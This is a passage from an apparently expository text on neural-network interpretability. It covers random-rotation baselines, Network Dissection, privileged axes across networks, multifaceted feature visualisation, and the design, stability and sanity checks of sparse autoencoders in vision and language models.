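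Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for the same illusion in images. For example, a channel's top images in ImageNet could be compared with its top images in a collection of street scenes or paintings. A synthesised image is also a partial check. But the BERT percentages come from one layer of one language model, so they may not apply to image networks.

### What a count needs for comparison

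Inspecting images can suggest what a target detects, and it can refute an explanation, as inspecting the second collection of sentences did for neuron 221. But inspection alone can't show that the target is a unit of the network's representation, because a randomly chosen direction may pass the same inspection.

The number of channels with coherent images is evidence for preferring channels only when compared with the number for random directions in the same layer. Suppose a researcher finds that 80 of 100 channels have coherent images. If 80 of 100 random directions also do, there is no reason to prefer channels. If only 30 do, channels have a clear advantage.

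The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Random sets of images show how readily people find patterns in the image collection, random directions show whether the chosen axes are special, and networks with random weights show whether training is responsible for the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons in general. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper suggests several baselines, including random rotations of a layer's activations, which change only the axes. Learned directions also need baselines. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that common scores for sparse autoencoders often fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

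To count coherent pictures fairly, researchers would also need to choose the channels and random directions before anyone saw the images, score all the images in the same way, and not tell the raters which images came from channels. They would need much larger samples than those in the BERT experiment. To detect a difference between 80% and 70% coherent pictures four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 300 channels and 300 random directions.

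## Experiments that rotate a layer's axes

Rotating a layer's activations replaces each channel with a random mixture of channels, which gives as many random directions to test as there are channels. A program can then score both sets the same way, without anyone judging images by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* and found that channels scored much higher than random directions, contrary to Szegedy and colleagues.

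### Scoring channels against labelled photographs

Network Dissection treats each channel as an attempt to mark where a concept appears in a photograph. To check these attempts, Bau and colleagues merged several collections of labelled images into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, which range from colours, materials and textures to object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a texture or scene label covers the whole image. The program scores a channel as follows:

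1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the channel's activation at every position.
2. It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed.
3. It compares the marked regions, M, with the labelled regions for a concept, L, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union:

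IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The program adds up both areas over all the relevant images before dividing. It then gives the channel the label of its best-scoring concept if that concept's IoU exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its labels, so ten channels labelled "dog" count once.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a channel's marked regions cover 0.5% of all pixels and lamps cover 2%. If the two were unrelated, the IoU would be about 0.004. The IoU reaches 0.04 when about a fifth of the marked area falls on lamps, wherever the rest falls. A channel that meets this threshold as a "lamp detector" can therefore easily be polysemantic. Zhou and colleagues show one channel in a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

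### Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer

Bau and colleagues applied the test to a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, using its last convolutional layer, conv5, which has 256 channels. They drew a rotation at random, with every rotation of the 256-dimensional space equally likely, and applied it to the layer's activations. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. If concepts lay along most directions, it would have matched about as many, though different ones.

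They also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of separate turns within planes, and the partial rotation Q^α turns each plane through a fraction α of its full angle. The number of concepts declined as α rose from 0 to 1. We would expect this if concepts lie close to channels, because a small rotation leaves each new axis near an old one. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on another set of scenes and the other on ImageNet. The number of concepts fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had started with more.

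The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts, so a concept counts only once however many axes match it. If many of the rotated axes match the same concept, the share of random directions that match some concept may have fallen by less. The rotated axes still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original axes, which is in line with the comparison in *Feature Visualization*.

### Good top images and poor scores

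For most concepts that Zhou and colleagues illustrate, the best single channel had both a higher IoU and more convincing top images than the best rotated direction. Heads were an exception, because the rotated direction's top images consistently showed heads even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the channel's.

This is probably part of why judgements by eye had found no difference. With 10,000 images and a 13 by 13 grid of positions, the top 0.5% contains 8,450 activations, and someone who looks at the top nine images sees very few of them. The feature that a random direction overlaps most can fill the first few images, while the next several thousand activations come from a mixture of features.

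The fixed list of concepts is a more serious limitation. Bau and colleagues warn that a channel gets a low score if it reliably detects something absent from Broden. The list also ignores distinctions of position, so a channel that responds only to left legs is scored against the general label "leg". When people judged the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes, they accepted 71% in conv5 but only 37% in the first layer. They accepted 82% of the first-layer labels that people had written. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to a lack of suitable colours and textures in Broden.

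Gaps in the list lower the scores of both channels and rotated directions, so they don't necessarily bias the comparison. They would bias it if rotated directions were more likely than channels to respond to consistent patterns that have no name. The 80% figure would then exaggerate the advantage of channels, and adding more nameable concepts to the list wouldn't reveal the error.

### Rotating before or after the nonlinearity

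Randomly rotating a layer's axes removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors but barely changed its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze the network up to pool5, the pooling step after conv5, and retrained the three layers above it from scratch, once on the original pool5 activations and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it, compared with 50.3% for the original network.

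When Brown and colleagues rotated the layers of a small convolutional network, retraining the layers above did not restore its accuracy. The network had classified the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 image collection with 92% accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation, froze that layer and retrained everything above it, then repeated this with the second layer and so on upwards. The error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error significantly, and more so in later layers.

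The two experiments applied the rotation at different points. In AlexNet, it came after the ReLU and pooling and just before a linear layer, so retraining could undo it in that layer's weights, as in a network without any nonlinearity. Brown and colleagues rotated the values before the ReLU, which then set a different set of them to zero, and no later weights can recover a distinction it has removed.

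As a control, Godfrey and colleagues altered one layer of a similar network before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Randomly reordering and rescaling the channels did much less harm than a random rotation, so the damage comes from mixing the channels rather than from changing the weights as such.

Brown and colleagues measured only accuracy, however. Their result shows that trained channels suit the ReLU much better than random mixtures do, but a channel could suit the ReLU without meaning anything to a person. We need the concept scores from AlexNet to judge whether channels are meaningful to people.

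Training conditions can also change the concept scores with little effect on accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without it, but the number of concepts fell considerably. They suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This is only a guess, and batch normalisation doesn't mix channels by itself, because it rescales each one separately.

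### Removing the ReLU or changing its axes

If the nonlinearity makes channels special, removing it should remove their advantage. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the Network Dissection rotation on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each residual block, the share of channels that matched a concept fell as the axes rotated. When they trained a ResNet-50 without that ReLU, rotation no longer reduced the share. In ConvNeXt, which also lacks a nonlinearity at that point, rotation increased the share.

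The modified ResNet-50 is the more informative comparison, because ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. Both networks without the ReLU matched far fewer concepts than the ordinary ResNet-50, whichever axes Godfrey and colleagues used. Removing the ReLU therefore seems to have eliminated the channels' advantage without improving random directions.

The rise in ConvNeXt is puzzling because the layer's original axes, even if arbitrary, should do no worse than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise inside a residual block of the modified ResNet-50. Possibly, a few prominent features are concentrated in a few channels. After a rotation, many axes would pick up some of each feature, and more of them might pass the threshold for the same few concepts. The share of matching channels would then rise even though the number of concepts did not.

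In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) changed the special axes instead of removing them. Bird trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, on MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. An activation function such as tanh normally acts on each neuron separately, but Bird applied it along other directions. Some networks used more directions than they had neurons, such as 48 directions for 24 neurons.

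To see where the activations lay, Bird took two of these special directions and swept a cone through a full circle in the plane containing them. At each angle, Bird measured the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone, which typically extended 26 degrees from its centre line. If the vectors cluster around the special directions, this fraction peaks whenever the cone points along one of them.

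After training, the peaks appeared at the special directions, whereas the same network had shown almost none before training. Sweeping the cone between ordinary neuron axes, or between random directions, produced no comparable pattern. No activation function came immediately before the layer Bird measured, so the clusters can't be a simple result of tanh squashing the values. Because Bird chose the directions and the activations clustered around them, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of existing networks.

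The networks were small, though, and Bird left out normalisation and used a plain form of gradient descent to avoid creating other special axes. The clustering also varied widely, with peaks that held around 90% of the data in some planes and hardly any peak in many others. In one arrangement of the special directions, the activations consistently pointed away from them. Maximising one of those directions would then produce a picture of something the layer seldom represents, so minimising it would be more informative.

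Clustering around a direction also doesn't show that the direction stands for a concept. Bird picked out a few directions that seemed to respond to sea and sky, to vehicles or to eyes, but describes these interpretations as subjective. Other directions showed no such preference.

### Whether separately trained networks share their axes

Another test of the axes needs no labels. If something about the task favours particular channels, two networks trained from different random weights should develop similar ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measured this similarity by showing both networks the same images and pairing their channels to maximise the average correlation between partners. When one layer has more channels than the other, a channel can split its match among several partners.

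The division matters because a simpler rule, which matches every channel to its best partner, favours large layers. Khosla and Williams give an example of two networks with nothing in common and a third that contains copies of the channels of both. Each of the first two scores a perfect 1 against the third under the simpler rule, but 0.5 with soft matching.

They then gradually rotated the axes of one network in each pair and recomputed the score. The score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This happened for two copies of ResNet20 with different starting weights, for ResNet20 paired with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and for networks trained on different image collections. A rotation preserves all the distances between a network's activation vectors, so the fall must come from the change of axes, which means the networks' own channels match better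 than random directions would.

Brown and colleagues, however, conclude that networks don't converge on a unique set of axes. Their measure is similar, since it also searches for the best one-to-one pairing, but they compared the result with different baselines:

| What the match between two trained networks is compared with | What the comparison tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same two networks after rotating one | Whether the axes agree more than random axes would | They do (Khosla and Williams) |
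| A perfect match | Whether both networks have the same channels | They don't (Brown and colleagues) |
| Two untrained networks | Whether training makes the neurons more alike | It doesn't, except in the narrowest networks (Brown and colleagues) |

These results are compatible. For example, all three rows of the table would hold if two trained networks had a score of 0.4, rotating one of them lowered the score to 0.3, and two untrained networks had a score of 0.5. Untrained networks may match well because their neurons mostly respond to simple properties such as brightness, which would limit how much the neurons can differ. A high correlation between two networks is therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless we know the scores for rotated and untrained networks.

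*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) adds a further baseline. It counts neurons that have a close match in another network, then repeats the count after scrambling which inputs correspond between the two networks. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number no longer grew steadily with network size. This rules out that large networks produce matches simply because they have more candidates.

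Because a layer has no unique set of axes, a feature visualisation of channel 151 in one network may have no counterpart in another. But when Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet three more times from new random weights, each version matched a similar number of concepts.

Early layers seem to influence which axes later layers use. Brown and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared frozen early blocks but started with different random weights elsewhere. Sharing only two blocks made the later neurons match much better across each pair, both in ConvNeXt and in a vision transformer.

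Some axes may also work better than others. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small classifiers, rewarding some for matching the channels of a reference network at a given layer and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer the reward applied to, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This suggests that the shared axes are useful. However, the matching score also depends on the layer's overall geometry, so the avoiding networks may have been less accurate because they needed a different geometry, not just different axes.

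### How close the axes are to the best ones

Comparing a network's axes with random rotations shows whether they are better than arbitrary ones, but not how much better they could be. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) added that upper limit by searching for the rotation that gives the best match. The paper studied the residual streams of 12 language models, where no ReLU acts on the coordinates.

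One test matched each unit in one model to the unit in another that correlated with it most, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the correlation was higher with the models' own axes in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation found gave a much higher correlation than either.

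The order was the same when they matched units to linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. A single rotation fitted to all 16 of their language tasks did about as well as a separate one for each task. So at least one set of perpendicular axes matches these properties much better than the network's own axes do. This doesn't rule out superposition, because a space with hundreds of dimensions can give a few properties an axis each, even if it doesn't have enough axes for all the features the model represents.

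*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied the sparse autoencoder from one copy of a small language model to the activations of other, separately trained copies. Depending on the place in the network, between 0 and 8% of the autoencoder's entries had a correlation above 0.5 with their activity in the original copy. Fitting a rotation between the copies raised this to between 15% and 51%, so much of the apparent difference in features was due to a difference in axes.

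The advantage of the models' own axes also seems to be mostly a product of training. De Varda and colleagues followed five sizes of one language model through training, starting from random weights. Before training, the difference between a model's own axes and rotated ones averaged 0.003, not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.014. Like earlier researchers who studied the residual stream, they consider the Adam optimiser a possible cause.

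These numbers may not apply to image networks. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent across image and sound networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between those networks and the brain. According to de Varda and colleagues, the axes of convolutional networks come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models do. A channel in a convolutional network is therefore probably a better target than a residual coordinate in a language model, though a rotation fitted to data may still find directions that match particular concepts more closely.

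## Visualising directions learned from data

If a channel responds to both cats and cars, researchers can replace it with new targets by fitting directions to recorded activations. Alternatively, they can keep the channel as the target and make several images, so that cats and cars appear separately.

### Several images of one channel

Repeating the optimisation from different random noise isn't enough to produce different images, so the method also needs something that makes them differ. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that Erhan and colleagues usually ended up with the same image wherever they started.

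*Feature Visualization* does this with a diversity term. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels i and j in a layer is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_p h(p, i) · h(p, j).

It then writes each matrix out as one long vector and penalises the cosine similarity between the vectors of different images.

Suppose an image has fur at one position and curves at another, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its flattened Gram matrix is (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the two positions gives the same matrix, so rearranging the picture does not improve the objective. An image with fur and curves at the same position has the matrix (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to the first. The term therefore rewards images that combine patterns differently, whatever their layout.

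For channel 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the images optimised for diversity had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But optimising for diversity can also add unrelated things, such as eyes, or divide a concept unnaturally, for example by failing to separate footballs from golf balls.

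Nguyen and colleagues leave the objective alone and change the starting image:

1. They collect photographs that activate the target. For an output unit they use the 1,300 or so training photographs of its class, and for a hidden unit the top 1,000 of 50,000 validation photographs.
2. They record a layer's activation vector for each photograph and reduce the vectors to two dimensions.
3. They divide the resulting points into ten clusters with k-means.
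4. They average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. They run activation maximisation from each of these blurry averages.

For the "grocery store" output, this produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. The network classified some of the fruit images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". Hidden units in every layer also had several facets, and those in higher layers had more. However, the number of facets is partly the researcher's choice, because k-means returns ten clusters even if the photographs don't fall into ten kinds.

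Both methods describe a channel more fully, but unit 55 still responds to both cats and cars. To separate the two, we need to visualise a different target.

### Factorising a table of activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, express several methods for finding directions as one problem. We record the activation vectors of many image patches and stack them in a table A, with one row per patch and one column per channel. We then look for a dictionary D, whose columns are directions, and a table Z of amounts such that

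A ≈ Z Dᵀ

with the smallest possible squared error. Each row of Z lists how much of each direction a patch contains. The methods differ in what they allow Z and D to be.

Suppose a layer has three channels. Like unit 55, the first responds to cats and cars. The second responds to whiskers and the third to metal. A cat produces the activations (4, 2, 0), a car produces (4, 0, 2), and a cat on a car produces (8, 2, 2).

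| Method | Constraint | Directions found, ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| k-means with three clusters | Each patch belongs to one cluster | Cat, car, and cat on a car |
| Principal component analysis, without subtracting the mean | Directions are perpendicular | (4, 1, 1) and (0, 1, −1) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in Z or D | (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2) |

Principal component analysis finds one direction that mixes cats with cars and another for whiskers minus metal. Non-negative matrix factorisation finds the cat and the car, and it describes the third patch as one of each. It assumes that a layer builds its activations only by adding parts together. The algorithm can start with random non-negative numbers in both tables, Z and D, then alternate between adjusting Z with D fixed and adjusting D with Z fixed to reduce the error.

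CRAFT, an earlier concept-extraction method, applies this factorisation to a network's activations. It needs non-negative activations, such as those a ReLU produces. For networks with negative activations, Fel and colleagues use variants that relax the constraints.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder solves a similar problem with a small network, which calculates the amounts for a new patch in one step. Chiaburu and colleagues write its two halves as

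z = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of entries z, usually much longer than h. The function σ, a ReLU or similar, sets most entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each active entry by its direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to rebuild h.

Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to reduce the squared error between h and ĥ. A penalty on the sum of the entries can keep most of them at zero. The common TopK design instead keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

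An autoencoder's dictionary can have more entries than the layer has channels, so it can in principle separate features in superposition. Chiaburu and colleagues write that the approach assumes there are many more concepts than dimensions, that the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. They also point out that a dictionary can meet all these conditions without its entries meaning anything to a person.

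### Encoder output and decoder direction

An entry's decoder direction is the pattern it adds to the reconstruction, while its encoder weights determine which images activate it, so the two can be quite different targets for visualisation.

In the example with three channels, the decoder direction for "cat" is (4, 2, 0). If we use these values as weights in a sum of the channels, a cat scores 20, a car 16, and a cat on a car 36. Maximising along this direction would tend to draw cars as well as cats, because both activate the first channel.

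An encoder could avoid the problem by giving the first channel no weight and halving the whisker activation. Its output would then be 1 for a cat, 0 for a car and 1 for a cat on a car, which is the correct amount of cat in each case. But maximising this output might produce whiskers without a cat. The encoder weights and decoder direction for this entry have a cosine similarity of only 0.45.

Trained autoencoders vary in how closely their encoder and decoder weights align. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) found two groups of entries, one in which the two sets of weights are well aligned and one in which the cosine between them is near zero. The second group consists of entries that collapsed during training and a small number whose weights are only weakly aligned.

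The autoencoder's nonlinearity also makes an entry exactly zero for most images, which can stall gradient ascent just as a channel's ReLU can. In a TopK autoencoder, an entry must also exceed most of the others to be active, so the optimiser may have to suppress other entries. The caption "feature 14 of the autoencoder" alone does not specify which of these quantities the researcher maximised.

Most work that synthesises inputs uses the encoder's output. *ADAPT* (2026), for example, searches for text prompts that activate an entry in a language model. Steering, which adds the decoder direction to a layer, instead shows what the later layers do with the pattern.

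### Curve detectors that no channel contains

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested autoencoders on a well-understood family of channels. Channels in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 detect curves at different orientations, but some orientations have no channel. If the network represents curves at those orientations with mixtures of channels, an autoencoder should find the mixtures.

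Gorton trained the autoencoder on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph, favouring positions with large activations. Gorton then tested it on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some entries closely matched the known curve channels, and others responded to orientations those channels did not cover.

This is better evidence than a set of clear pictures, because earlier work on the channels had shown where the gaps were and the autoencoder was not trained on the artificial curves. But the new entries may not correspond to separate detectors in the network. A curve halfway between the preferred orientations of two channels would activate both moderately, and an autoencoder could give that pattern its own entry.

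The autoencoders also divided some polysemantic channels. Channel 376, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, contributed to one entry for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Channel 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, contributed mainly to three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the double-curve entry was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry's highest activation fell and the single-curve entries' highest activations rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means a setting the researcher chooses affects whether "double curve" appears as a concept.

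Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't try to show how common they are. The original autoencoders also covered only one branch of the layer, on the assumption that each feature would stay within a branch. When Gorton later trained on all the branches together, many features were spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the restriction to one branch affects them less than other features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports features spread across layers.

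Gorton's feature visualisations also needed a correction to the software. Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalisation step, which significantly changed the network's behaviour.

### Raw channels and autoencoder entries in Stable Diffusion

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared images synthesised to maximise a raw channel with images synthesised to maximise an autoencoder entry. They studied a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation over up to 1,000 time-steps. They took both kinds of target from one attention layer, for which other researchers had already trained an autoencoder.

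For each target, they chose up to three time-steps at which that target was often among the most active. They made a starting image by steering the model towards the target, then optimised the image's compressed representation for 100 steps.

| Target | What the images showed | Highest activation | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | Animal eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
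| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two others | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Entry 9984 | Diagonal strokes from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | Maximum of 3 to 4 |

Another autoencoder entry, 10331, produced human figures at two of its three time-steps. Other entries produced cables, roses, waterfall foam and an inward perspective. The photographs and paintings that activated these entries mostly showed the same things, but those for entry 9984 had so little else in common that the shared diagonal was hard to see without the synthesised images.

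Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that separating features with an autoencoder makes the pictures much more interpretable. They suggest that the optimiser found unnatural peaks of the raw channels, since the activations were far above the normal range. But the activation for entry 9984 was also about three times its normal maximum, so extreme activation doesn't explain why some pictures are clear and others aren't.

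They studied one layer of one model, judged all the images by eye, and described selected cases. They say "many" autoencoder entries produced clear images but don't give a count. The raw channels also looked better in the calibration tests than in the main comparison. With a steered starting image, channel 19 showed trees and hills, channel 22 a piece of wood with a hole, and channel 30 flowers.

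The regularisation differed too. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings that looked best for each kind of target. Raw channels got total variation and gradient smoothing. Entries got neither, but had a penalty to keep the mean and spread of the compressed representation near normal. The steering was also ten times as strong for entries. Tuning each side separately is reasonable for comparing the best pictures each can produce. But they attribute the whole difference to the autoencoder, and we can't do that when the settings also differ.

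These settings can change the apparent concept. The visualisation of entry 14 looked like a muddy crowd until stronger random transformations made it look like cables, which also appeared in the entry's dataset images. The starting image matters even more, because optimisation from random noise produced only noise for both kinds of target. Some of what the visualisations show could therefore come from the steered starting image. This seems unlikely for entry 9984, since the steered images had no consistent diagonal. For entry 10331, the images at the third time-step were plain and resembled the starting image.

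Still, if a pattern appears across random seeds and time-steps, and matches an entry's dataset images but not the starting image, that is reasonable evidence that the entry responds to the pattern. The study includes several such entries. It doesn't measure how much more often entries produce clear pictures than channels do, and counting both under the same settings would be an easy next step.

### Vision transformers

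For transformers that classify or embed images, published visualisations of individual entries mostly use photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues synthesised images for sums of six entries, but synthesised images of a single entry seem to be rare. *SALVE* synthesises images for entries in a convolutional network, but for a vision transformer it marks the relevant part of a photograph, such as a church building or a springer spaniel.

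Marking the patches where an entry is active can mislead in a transformer, because attention mixes information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the input patches that caused them, which were often not the patches where the entry was active. One entry seemed to detect an open mouth but also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches they identified as causes into images restored the activation better than inserting the patches where the entry was most active. A synthesised image could help here, because the optimiser has to supply whatever context the entry needs.

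### Concepts that the design can and can't find

There is often more than one way to divide activations. Suppose the cat now activates the metal channel slightly and the car activates the whisker channel slightly, giving (4, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 2). Non-negative factorisation can use these two vectors as its directions, but it can also use (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), since two thirds of the first plus one third of the second gives (4, 2, 1), and the reverse mix gives (4, 1, 2). Both dictionaries rebuild the cat and the car perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the method. A method designed to use few active entries would choose the first dictionary, because each patch then needs only one direction.

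*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoders of different autoencoders are biased towards different kinds of features. An entry with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose a fur channel gives 0 for bare skin, 2 for short fur and 6 for long fur. No single ReLU entry can respond to short fur alone, because one that switches on above a threshold will also respond to long fur, and one that switches on below a threshold will also respond to bare skin.

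A TopK autoencoder separates concepts by their angle, so it can't separate concepts that differ only in strength along one direction. It also uses the same number of dictionary entries for every input, which suits concepts that all vary in the same number of ways.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, which gives each entry a reference point and activates the entries whose points are nearest. With reference points at 0, 2 and 6, short fur can activate only the middle entry. They compared the designs on several datasets:

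- **Clusters of different strengths.** They scored how well an entry's activity matched a cluster, on a scale where 1 is perfect. ReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. SpaDE scored 1 on both.
- **Clusters of different dimensions.** The clusters varied in between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of the variation in a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension.
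- **Photographs.** They trained autoencoders with 200 entries on DINOv2, a vision transformer, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the entries that best matched single classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as "French horn" and "gas pump".

The test on photographs is the most relevant to visualisation, but it used only ten very different classes and counted each class as one concept. An autoencoder that separates fins from scales could therefore score worse than one with a single entry for fish. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is best for every purpose. It assumes that concepts are separated by distance, which may not be true of all of them.

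The design also affects which objective makes sense. A SpaDE entry represents a reference point in activation space, so maximising a weighted sum of channels would push the image's activations past it. Minimising the distance to that point, as *The Mind's Eye* does with cluster centres, would suit it better.

### Training the same autoencoder again

The entries an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared training runs of autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on a language model and found that only 30% of the entries were shared across runs. If the entries were simply there in the network to be found, each run should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's output as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not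 as a list of the features that the model truly uses.

Fel and colleagues found similar instability in vision. They paired the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, the average was around 0.5, which they interpreted, as a first approximation, as half the concepts staying the same and half being new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees, which would be worse for anyone trying to reproduce a particular picture. Older factorisation methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

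Their solution requires every direction to be a weighted average of recorded activation vectors, with no negative weights. In the example with (4, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 2), this rules out (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), because no such average of the two patches can produce them. The resulting autoencoders were about as stable as the older methods, and a slightly relaxed version rebuilt the activations as well as ordinary autoencoders. But the stability comes partly from the constraint itself. If every cat in the data sat on a car, the constraint would rule out a direction for cats alone in every run.

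Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and found that entries reappeared, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, about 75% of the time on average. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

The stable entries contributed most to reconstructing the activations. Removing them harmed the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable entries, a ratio that roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The unstable entries also tended to correspond to superficial features, such as word fragments. Together, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so the autoencoders seem to differ in the axes they learn within that region.

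It would be natural for an autoencoder's features to change with the size of its dictionary when a concept varies in several ways. The orientations of a curve, for example, form a circle. Eight dictionary entries could cover the circle in steps of 45 degrees, and the first could go anywhere on it. Sixteen entries would divide it more finely. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and others who found that features do change with dictionary size. A picture of one of these entries would accurately show a curve, but the number of curve detectors would depend on the autoencoder.

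Training settings also affect how many entries are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of entries were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when the limit was 128, and almost none when it was 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which entries would reappear, so a researcher may be able to choose stable targets without training many autoencoders. These figures come from language models and may differ for images.

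### Random baselines

An entry could be stable and have clear examples even if the autoencoder hasn't learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines this in two ways.

The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the features; one found only three. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, which shows that the features were recoverable. With more realistic data, in which some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

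In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if a network represents sparse features linearly, sparse coding can recover them, though not their order. Even then, a particular autoencoder may fail to recover them.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on language models with some of the weights held at or near random values. The following results are for one design and one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

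| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Accuracy at predicting a concept from one entry | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Their conclusion that the baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard measures is a little too strong. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variation in all 30 comparisons, at prediction in 21 and at editing in 20. But the margins for prediction and editing were often small, given how much of the baseline was random.

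The baseline with a nearly random decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction can meet this condition and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its start. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines which inputs activate an entry, was also free to learn. It therefore isn't very surprising that a language model could describe these entries almost as well as fully trained ones, with average scores of 0.88 for these entries and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

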